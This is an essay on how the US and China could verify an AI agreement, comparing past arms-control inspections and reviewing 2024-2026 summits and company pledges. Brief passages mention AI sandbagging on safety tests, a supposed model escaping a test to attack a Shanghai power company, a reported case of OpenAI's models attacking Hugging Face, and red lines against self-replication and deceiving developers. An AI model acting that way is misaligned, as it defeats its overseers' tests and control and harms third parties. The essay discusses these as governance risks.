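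In 1991 the industry even proposed opening every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients to random inspections, which would have spread the burden across more countries. The US government liked the idea at first, then narrowed it to protect sensitive military sites. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that protecting military secrets was a much bigger problem for negotiators than protecting trade secrets, although American officials often stressed trade secrets. It is therefore easy to exaggerate how much the industry shaped the treaty.

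Under the treaty, inspectors give a plant 48 hours' notice if it handles chemicals in the middle risk category, and they can stay for up to 96 hours. The company can cover sensitive equipment, and its government can reject individual inspectors in advance. American officials expected about 2,000 sites to file reports and about 40 to receive a routine inspection each year.

Kathleen Bailey, a critic from a government weapons laboratory, told the senators that these protections could fail. In a mock inspection of a rocket propellant plant, samples taken outside the building had revealed classified details of the ingredients and production process. A Commerce Department official replied that escorts had procedures to limit what the inspectors' instruments showed. Bailey answered that an inspector could secretly collect a sample with a device that looked like a pen. Eleven years later, the chemical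 industry's global association reported no major problems with how the inspectors protected business secrets (ICCA's *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

Rivals learned less from the inspections than this cooperation might suggest. ICCA regards routine visits as a way to build confidence, not to catch violators. Any member that suspects a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. In 2017 the inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, but they had checked only those weapons. The next year, somebody used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

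### The United States opens its nuclear plants

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and requires the others to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors check that nobody diverts material from power stations and fuel plants to make bombs. During the negotiations, industrial countries without nuclear weapons objected that their companies would have to pay for the inspections and risk losing trade secrets, while American competitors would not.

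According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, President Lyndon Johnson answered this objection in 1967 by offering to accept the same inspections at all American nuclear sites except those with direct national security significance. Under the agreement, which took effect in 1980, the International Atomic Energy Agency could choose from a list of eligible plants, examine their records and measure their nuclear material. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, still describes the agreement's purpose as showing other countries that inspections won't put their plants at an economic disadvantage.

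Other countries learned almost nothing about American weapons from this, because the offer excluded those weapons. But they could see that American companies would face similar costs and risks. A State Department analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, calls the offer "critical" to winning over some of these countries, although a government has reason to speak well of its own concession.

An American president could make a similar offer for AI by opening commercial data centres to inspection before China opened its own. That might answer a Chinese company's complaint about unfair burdens. It would do much less to reassure Chinese officials worried about military AI if the offer excluded military data centres, as Johnson's excluded weapons plants.

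### Drug companies and the failed biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal verification system, as NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, points out. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added one. It would have required countries to declare sites that could make biological weapons, and allowed routine visits to those sites and investigations of suspected violations.

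The American drug industry accepted declarations and investigations under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention but opposed routine visits, which it thought would endanger trade secrets for too little benefit. A badly organised visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in 1994 had already made companies wary. No inspections ever took place under the protocol, because the United States withdrew its support on 25 July 2001 and the talks collapsed.

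Historians disagree about how much the companies influenced the withdrawal. Two months before it, Democracy Now!'s *Confidential Bush Administration Review Urges Scrapping Protocol* named drug and biotechnology companies and the Pentagon among the protocol's most powerful opponents. The companies' demands for limits on access had weakened the draft, which gave officials another reason to doubt that it would detect violations. But the Defense Department and the CIA also had secret research on biological defence to protect.

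Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed even if the United States had not withdrawn, because some other states were trying to weaken the convention. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, later complained that too many delegates had treated the chemical treaty as a model, calling it "a second albatross around the neck" of the talks (Dando and Whitby, 2025).

The drug companies were open to some inspections. Their trade association had supported ratifying the chemical treaty, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. After the protocol failed, more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers helped the think tank CSIS plan trial inspections for biological weapons. Companies had done the same work for the chemical treaty while governments were still negotiating it.

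Biological weapons are also harder to check than chemical ones, because an army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, but a biological weapon can start from a vial. Like a biological weapon, a finished AI model is easy to hide, since it fits on a few drives. But training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which, like chemical stockpiles, are much easier to find. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore start with the chips.

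### What a verifier would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four claims that a country would have to prove: that its declared models come from the code and data it says they do, that their test results are genuine, that its known data centres have done no other large-scale work, and that it has no hidden data centres.

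A government that wants to cheat will do it where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in known data centres but only 20% of those in hidden ones, it will build a hidden one, and its chance of being caught will be 20%. Better meters in the known data centres wouldn't raise that chance.

| Method | What it can detect | How a cheat might evade it | Does it exist yet? |
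|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Chips missing from declared sites | Smuggling; reporting working chips as scrapped | Sales records exist, but not a shared international register |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared equipment at a known site | Using another site; moving work between visits | Usable now, but it takes many inspectors |
| Records of computing work | A secret or mislabelled training run | Forged records; training disguised as other work | Parts exist, but nobody has proved a full system against a determined state |
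| Staff interviews and whistleblowing | Secret projects and false declarations | A small, loyal team; rehearsed answers | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Shared evaluators | A declared model that fails an agreed test | Submitting a different model | National testers exist, but not a secure testing site that rivals trust |
| Satellites and spying | Large building projects; secret programmes | Disguised buildings; tight security | In use now, but hard to show to others as proof |

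Baker and colleagues want several independent kinds of checks, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them. They describe six: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. But the checks may not be independent, because one bribed official might be able to defeat two of them.

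Methods that rely on people could start soonest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre inspection as ready to use, but warns that inspections need a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would look for active deception and take some chips apart, aren't yet feasible.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that compliance with rules on what data centres compute can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. New monitoring devices outside the chips might take only months to build and install. Adding features to the chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to design and produce new chips and data centres would have to replace their old ones. Verifying rules on AI in weapons would be much harder, because weapons move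 around and armies don't want foreigners to examine them.

Some governments may prefer to avoid having to check what companies in rival states do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that the United States might not need international cooperation if strict chip export controls and very strong security preserved its lead. However, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly don't have security that strong yet.

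### Following one promise through a check

Suppose the United States and China agree that companies must test a model before training it past 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Training would have to pause at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold, and could continue only if the partly trained model passed agreed tests for hacking and biological weapons.

An American company declares a training run by telling the inspectors which data centre it will use, how many chips it will use and for how long. It also gives them a digital fingerprint of its code and data, a short string of characters calculated from the files. The string doesn't reveal what the files contain, but recalculating it will give a different string if the company has changed even one character of them.

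The inspectors now need to know whether the company, or anyone else in the country, is secretly training another large model. If sales records show a million chips in the country and the declared sites hold 970,000, then 30,000 chips, or 3%, are missing. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, the missing chips could reach the threshold for a forbidden model in about 96 days. Some of them may have broken, so the inspectors would need to see the scrap.

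If each missing chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, all 30,000 need 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. Satellite images might reveal a new building with that much cooling equipment, but the owner could put it next to an aluminium smelter that uses far more power. The owner could also spread the chips over 30 sites that use 1.5 megawatts each. Harack and colleagues assume that splitting training this way will become practical with little loss of efficiency.

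Consumer graphics chips are another possible gap, because the best of them are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of chip tracking and other enforcement methods, does not cover them or the legal and commercial obstacles to tracking.

A company could also cheat inside a declared data centre. Suppose it declares that the 100,000 chips there only answer customers' questions. If it secretly uses a tenth of them for training, it reaches the threshold in 289 days. A power meter with a 10% margin of error might never detect the training. A tap on the cables between the chips would be more likely to detect it, because chips that train a model together exchange data in a different pattern from chips that answer questions.

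The inspectors also have to check the declared training run. The company saves copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspectors choose some of the stretches between copies and repeat them on a small group of computers that both sides trust. If the company faked 1% of the stretches and the inspectors repeat 300 chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of repeating at least one fake.

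But the inspectors might not recognise a fake. Honestly repeating the same computation can produce slightly different results because chips don't always round numbers in the same order, so inspectors have to allow small differences. A cheat could design data that keeps a fake within that allowance. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop better tests for such forgeries.

Staff interviews could reveal things that inspecting the machines doesn't. Inspectors might ask engineers separately what they worked on in March, and follow up if one mentions a project that the company never declared. This works better when a secret project needs many people. It also depends on legal protection, because an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret government project could otherwise go to prison.

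When the run reaches 10²⁵ operations, the company submits the model for testing. The model's fingerprint lets the evaluators confirm that the run produced it and that the company hasn't substituted a less dangerous one. However, the model may do worse on the tests than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. If better training methods later produce an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold, its developer will not have to test it. Baker and colleagues warn that proving compliance with a technical rule doesn't prove that the rule makes anyone safer.

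### Reassuring a rival without helping it

Evidence that reassures a rival can also help it steal a model or plan an attack. An inspector who can open every cabinet to look for undeclared chips will also learn where the guards stand and which network equipment the company uses. A tap that reads the traffic between chips could be used to copy the model's weights. A company that kept its weights on an isolated network, as level 5 security requires, would also have trouble admitting foreign monitoring equipment.

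Test results are sensitive too. If China learned that the best American model couldn't break into a certain type of control system, it could spend its money protecting something else.

Chemical companies could protect their secrets during inspections by covering a sensitive machine and letting inspectors see the rest of the plant. This is harder in a data centre, because the chips that inspectors most need to check also hold the company's most valuable secrets.

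Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative say an ideal system would show that a country is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. To get close to this ideal, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the rivals build, inspect and guard together. In the example above, the American company would send its encrypted model there. The neutral computers would check the model's fingerprint, run China's secret tests on it and report only whether it passed. This would hide the model from China and the tests from the company, so the company couldn't train the model to pass them.

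Even if each test returned only a yes or no, a rival that could keep submitting new tests would gradually learn what the model can do, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish between about a million possibilities. The agreement would have to limit the number of tests and let a reviewer see the secret tests to check that each one measures what it is supposed to measure.

The fingerprints also have to come from equipment that both sides trust. Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing", a feature that can keep data hidden while proving which program ran. China would have to trust an American chip designer such as Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust Huawei. Neither could easily check the other's chips, because examining the full structure of an advanced chip destroys it.

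The alternative is to put simpler devices on the network that both sides can inspect or make together in an older factory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data passing through the links between a data centre's computers and the outside world. There are far fewer of these links than chips. But somebody could bypass the recorders by hiding a cable or carrying in a hard drive, so inspectors would still have to search the building.

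Of these two approaches, confidential computing could start sooner, because some of the chips are already in use. But its weaknesses matter more here than in ordinary business, because a rival state has to worry that a foreign intelligence service might have helped design the chip, which isn't usually a concern for a bank hiding data from a cloud provider.

### Would neutral inspectors help?

Inspectors from a neutral body would have less reason to steal an American company's methods than Chinese inspectors would. But they might know less about frontier models, since most people who have trained one work for companies in the two countries under inspection. A neutral body would have to hire some of these people and stop them from passing secrets to their former employers.

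An AI inspectorate would also need the power to start investigations on its own. The chemical treaty's inspectorate can't open one itself, even when it hears credible allegations, according to the OPCW (2025). A member state has to request one. If an AI inspectorate had the same rule, a small country that suspected an American or Chinese violation might stay quiet to protect its trade.

The IAEA reports apparent violations to other states, mainly through the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any punishment. So in an agreement between those two countries, the most likely penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying. Neutral inspectors could still help by giving that side an early and credible warning.

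Rivals can also send their own inspectors. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed Soviet teams to inspect two American plants run by private contractors, including a missile factory in Utah. A government trusts its own inspectors more than anyone else's, but the host country is more wary of them. The missile inspections worked partly because inspectors could learn a good deal by measuring what left the factory. This would be harder with AI models, which can leave a data centre as a stream of data.

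A company won't admit inspectors just because its government signed a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, so each member had to pass laws requiring its companies to comply. American officials told the Senate in 1997 that they would obtain a search warrant if a company refused entry. The 2026 accord doesn't give foreign inspectors a right to enter a company's premises.

### Why a clean audit wouldn't satisfy a rival

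The accord's external auditors will do a different job from international inspectors.

| | Audit under the 2026 accord | Verification a rival could trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The company | The rival, or a body that both sides accept |
| What they check | Whether the company's controls work as it intended | Whether the country is keeping an agreed rule |
| Where they look | Wherever the company gives access | All large data centres, plus a search for hidden ones |
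| Who gets the result | The company and its board | The rival, even if it learns only "yes" or "no" |
| What a refusal of access means | Possibly a dispute about the contract | A possible sign of cheating |

Robert Trager, a leader of the Oxford project, makes a similar distinction in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (2025). A developer can question its own system in any way it likes, but an outside verifier has to judge a system run by someone else, who may want to deceive the verifier.

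An auditor with good access still depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic, for example, could redact evidence from METR's report. American readers who trust METR can learn something from its conclusions anyway, but a Chinese ministry would have less reason to trust them, because an American company approved what an American evaluator could publish about it.

Audits could make later verification easier. If an auditor took digital fingerprints of a company's training records each month and deposited them with a neutral body, inspectors who arrived two years later could tell whether anyone had changed the records since. They would still have to check whether the original records were accurate.

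The accord's audits also cover only the companies that signed it. Even if all six passed, Amazon, which did not sign, or a military laboratory could be training the model that China was worried about.

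## What have the United States and China signalled to each other so far?

Neither the United States nor China lets the other inspect its AI companies, so each has to judge the other by what its leaders say and what its companies and armed forces do. The two governments have agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold talks on AI and warn each other about accidents, but they have not agreed to limit what their companies build.

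### Statements from three summits

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting state this in nearly the same words. Six months earlier, an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to make this promise, so China had changed its position. The promise covers only the decision itself, so a country could keep it and still let software identify incoming missiles and recommend a response to a president with ten minutes to decide. The promise also required little of either country, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles.

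US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks but did not issue a joint statement. Under Trump, trade negotiators resumed the talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention, but they may also be tempted to give up a safety measure in exchange for a tariff cut.

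Xi then visited Washington. Hours before the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Standing beside Trump later that day, Xi said AI's development must always remain under human control.

Each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced both, but called the first a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed to use that term instead of "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The Chinese list, published the same day, doesn't use the term, though the difference in name hardly matters.

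Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

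Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks and for human control. It doesn't mention military decisions or attribute any remark about AI to Trump.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Joint written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use them | The same | None; matching separate statements |
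| Regular talks, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" | None; separate lists |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | None; separate lists |
| General safety, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | Coordination against risks; AI under human control | None |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Humans always involved; no autonomy in major actions | Absent from the official account | None |

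Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) confirms that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Xi may well have agreed to it during the talks, but if a Chinese general later ignored it, American officials could cite only Bessent's television interview.

Bessent's wording leaves a great deal open, even if both governments accept it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither has explained how the understanding would work. During the war on Iran, an AI-enabled American system called Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek. One officer approving 1,000 targets in that time would have about 86 seconds for each, so a human would be involved in every decision but might do no more than press a button.

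### What the incident channel could do

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. Suppose an American company's model escapes from a test and breaks into a power company's computers in Shanghai. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States and have to guess whether the US government ordered it. A call from Washington within the hour, with the addresses the model is using and instructions for blocking it, could keep the accident from becoming a crisis.

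A government that had ordered the attack could make the same call and describe it as an accident. The warning would be more believable if it included details an attacker would want to keep secret, such as a full record of what the model had done. A company might not want to give those details to a foreign government, and nobody has said whether the US government would require it to.

Public statements also don't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned against "illusions" about the countries' differences, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The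 dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

### Chinese companies' promises

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed AI Safety Commitments. They signed through the AI Industry Alliance, which a research academy under China's industry ministry helps run. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their models, and study the dangers of frontier systems.

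Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), found that these commitments closely resembled Western ones. The Chinese commitments lack the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. The alliance released a revised version in July 2025 with new language on frontier risks and international cooperation.

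Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the first Seoul signatories, but it apparently never published the safety framework it had promised. In January 2025, a month before the framework was due, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The blacklisting doesn't excuse the missing framework, but it may have discouraged other Chinese companies from signing foreign safety pledges.

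Voluntary promises matter less in China because the state already has legal powers that the US government lacks. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A technical standard from February 2024, which CSET has translated into English, lists 31 risks. It requires a company to prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them.

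China requires the kind of review before release that Trump has rejected, but its review mainly covers risks other than dangerous capabilities. Many of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination and personal data, and a model that could help someone break into a power station could still pass. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they don't cover a dangerous model that stays inside a laboratory.

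Chinese policy increasingly addresses the dangers that worry Western researchers. In September 2025, a revised national safety framework, which is advisory, gave more attention to loss of control and to models that could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added the law's first explicit reference to AI and called for better risk monitoring, but it set no threshold at which a company must stop.

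The same state powers worry Americans. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work. A 2021 regulation gives makers of network products two days to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry. If a Chinese company's model finds such a flaw in one of the company's own products, officials may learn of it before foreign users can protect themselves. Beijing's control over companies makes them more likely to obey an order to hold back, but it doesn't show that Beijing would give one.

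### Moonshot makes its model a worse hacker

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still above its predecessor's 33%.

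The sacrifice can look large or small depending on how these figures are compared. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the model failed twice as many as it would have otherwise (19% instead of 9.5%). But Moonshot still gained 48 percentage points over the earlier model, more than four-fifths of the 57.5 it could have gained.

The innocent explanation is a good one because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model's weights, and did so on 4 November. Most safeguards fail once users have the weights, but leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model might still help. A determined attacker could restore it with further training, but that takes skill and suitable data.

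Moonshot also had commercial reasons. American and British testers had examined the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3 model in July, so it knew that foreign governments were watching. American companies increasingly use Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk and proposed barring the models from federal contract work, according to The Record. Looking careful helps a company keep those users.

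The 90.5% figure is the most troubling one for a rival state. Moonshot must have measured it on a model that had kept the material, or estimated it from one. The company may therefore have a model on its servers that is better at hacking than the public version, and Chinese intelligence could demand it. A Chinese government that wanted to attack American networks would lose almost nothing if the public received a weaker model. It might even prefer this, since criminals can also use a downloadable model against Chinese companies.

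American officials who find that reading persuasive should expect Chinese officials to apply it to Anthropic, which kept its Mythos model from the public while American agencies used it. Moonshot's restraint is easier to check in one respect, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test whether it is as weak at hacking as the company reported. Outsiders can't do this with a closed American model. However, testing the published weights can't prove that Moonshot has no stronger version.

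I think Moonshot's decision is decent evidence that the company cares about preventing misuse, or at least about its reputation for doing so. We can infer very little from it about the Chinese state's intentions.

### Chips, alliances and weapons

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders didn't resolve the dispute. Analysts told CNA that the new limits would test the two countries' fragile détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

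Export controls make it harder for China to believe an American offer of restraint. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and both countries agree to pause training for six months. If China can buy chips during the pause, it is still six months behind at the end. If only American companies can add chips, China falls further behind, and a proposal presented as a safety measure has helped the United States win. American officials can answer that China might use the chips for weapons or break the pause. That may be true, but those concerns also give China reason to doubt that the controls would end if its companies behaved well.

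The same month, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* attributes the news to the Financial Times. Protecting a supply network can be purely defensive, since a country like Britain might want to avoid relying on a single Chinese supplier. But if the nine governments also coordinated their export controls, Chinese companies would have fewer places to buy what the United States refused to sell them.

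In July 2026 China launched its own coalition, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes it as an offer to share AI with poorer countries instead of leaving the technology to a few American companies.

Military conduct on both sides also seems inconsistent with the promises from Shenzhen. Nine months before Bessent's announcement, the Pentagon had cut off Anthropic for refusing to allow lethal autonomous warfare. The two positions are compatible because the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limit, but a Chinese analyst could reasonably give more weight to the punishment than to the interview. American officials have accused DeepSeek of aiding China's military and intelligence services, and Chinese military researchers have published work on a tool they built from one of Meta's downloadable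 models.

Trump has explained his reluctance to add safety rules by saying he wants to preserve America's lead, and other American officials and companies have warned that restraint would help China. Chinese officials hear this argument too. If American officials believe that every month of caution helps China, Chinese officials should expect them to abandon caution as soon as the race gets close.

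### How each side reads the other's pledges

There is little public evidence of how Chinese officials interpret American companies' promises. Official statements are mostly about governments, and rarely about what OpenAI or Anthropic has pledged. For example, after the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

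At a Paris meeting in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued that open models let more people find and fix problems, and that the secrecy of big American companies made people uneasy. On this view, an American company that keeps its model closed for safety is asking the world to trust it without evidence. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan doesn't speak for Beijing, but its complaint matches China's objection to the chip controls.

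American companies have given Chinese readers other reasons for suspicion. Dario Amodei has proposed a worldwide slowdown that would include China and has campaigned for tighter controls on chip sales to China. Both positions may come from a sincere fear of what powerful AI could do in the wrong hands, but from Beijing they can look like a single plan to slow China down.

Americans have more published material on Chinese companies, and have mostly judged them harshly. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That is a serious weakness, but CAISI is also tasked with promoting American dominance, which gives Chinese readers a reason to distrust the comparison.

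The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek a failing grade in its July 2025 safety index. It cautioned that Chinese companies rely less on publishing their own safety policies because the government already regulates them. A low score may therefore show that a company discloses little, not that it takes no precautions, and Americans will sometimes be wrong to treat a Chinese company's silence as proof of carelessness. Chinese officials will also sometimes be wrong if they treat every American safety document as marketing.

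### Talking without governments

Companies and scientists have tried to build trust between the two countries directly. The Financial Times revealed in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. The Chinese side included Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions, but the large Chinese technology companies did not attend. Without them, the talks could help each side understand the other's fears but could not produce a commitment between competitors.

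Scientists have gone further on paper. In March 2024, at a meeting in Beijing organised by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western researchers agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without human approval
- seeking to increase its own power
- helping people build weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
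- deceiving its developers about its abilities or its likelihood of crossing the other lines

The signatories included the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists. Their agreement showed that experts from the two countries can describe the same dangers in the same words, even though their governments could not agree on what to call a dialogue. The agreement did not oblige any company to test for the red lines or to stop when a model came close to one.

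The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua have discussed military AI since 2019 and produced a shared glossary. The glossary matters because the Shenzhen understanding would be worth more if both governments had agreed on what "autonomous" and "major military action" mean. Participants had discussed AI and nuclear weapons before the Lima statement, but there is no public proof that they influenced it. In October 2026, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on another Brookings discussion, about how to make the new official talks useful. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

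Executives can also address a rival government in public. In September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council, on which China has a permanent seat, for shared rules and incident reporting. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. The day before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so Chinese diplomats had little reason to treat the executives' statements as American policy.

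Cooperation can work better when it doesn't require a promise. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, staff there tried to defend their systems with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that they had used an open Chinese model instead. The company could run the model on its own computers and see whether it helped, so it didn't need to trust Beijing's intentions.

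Scientists could make the official incident channel more useful in a similar way, by agreeing on what counts as a serious incident and which records would show that a break-in was accidental. But they need their governments' permission even for that. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The researchers who know most about frontier models would be the most useful in such talks, but they are also the ones both governments have the strongest reasons to keep at home.
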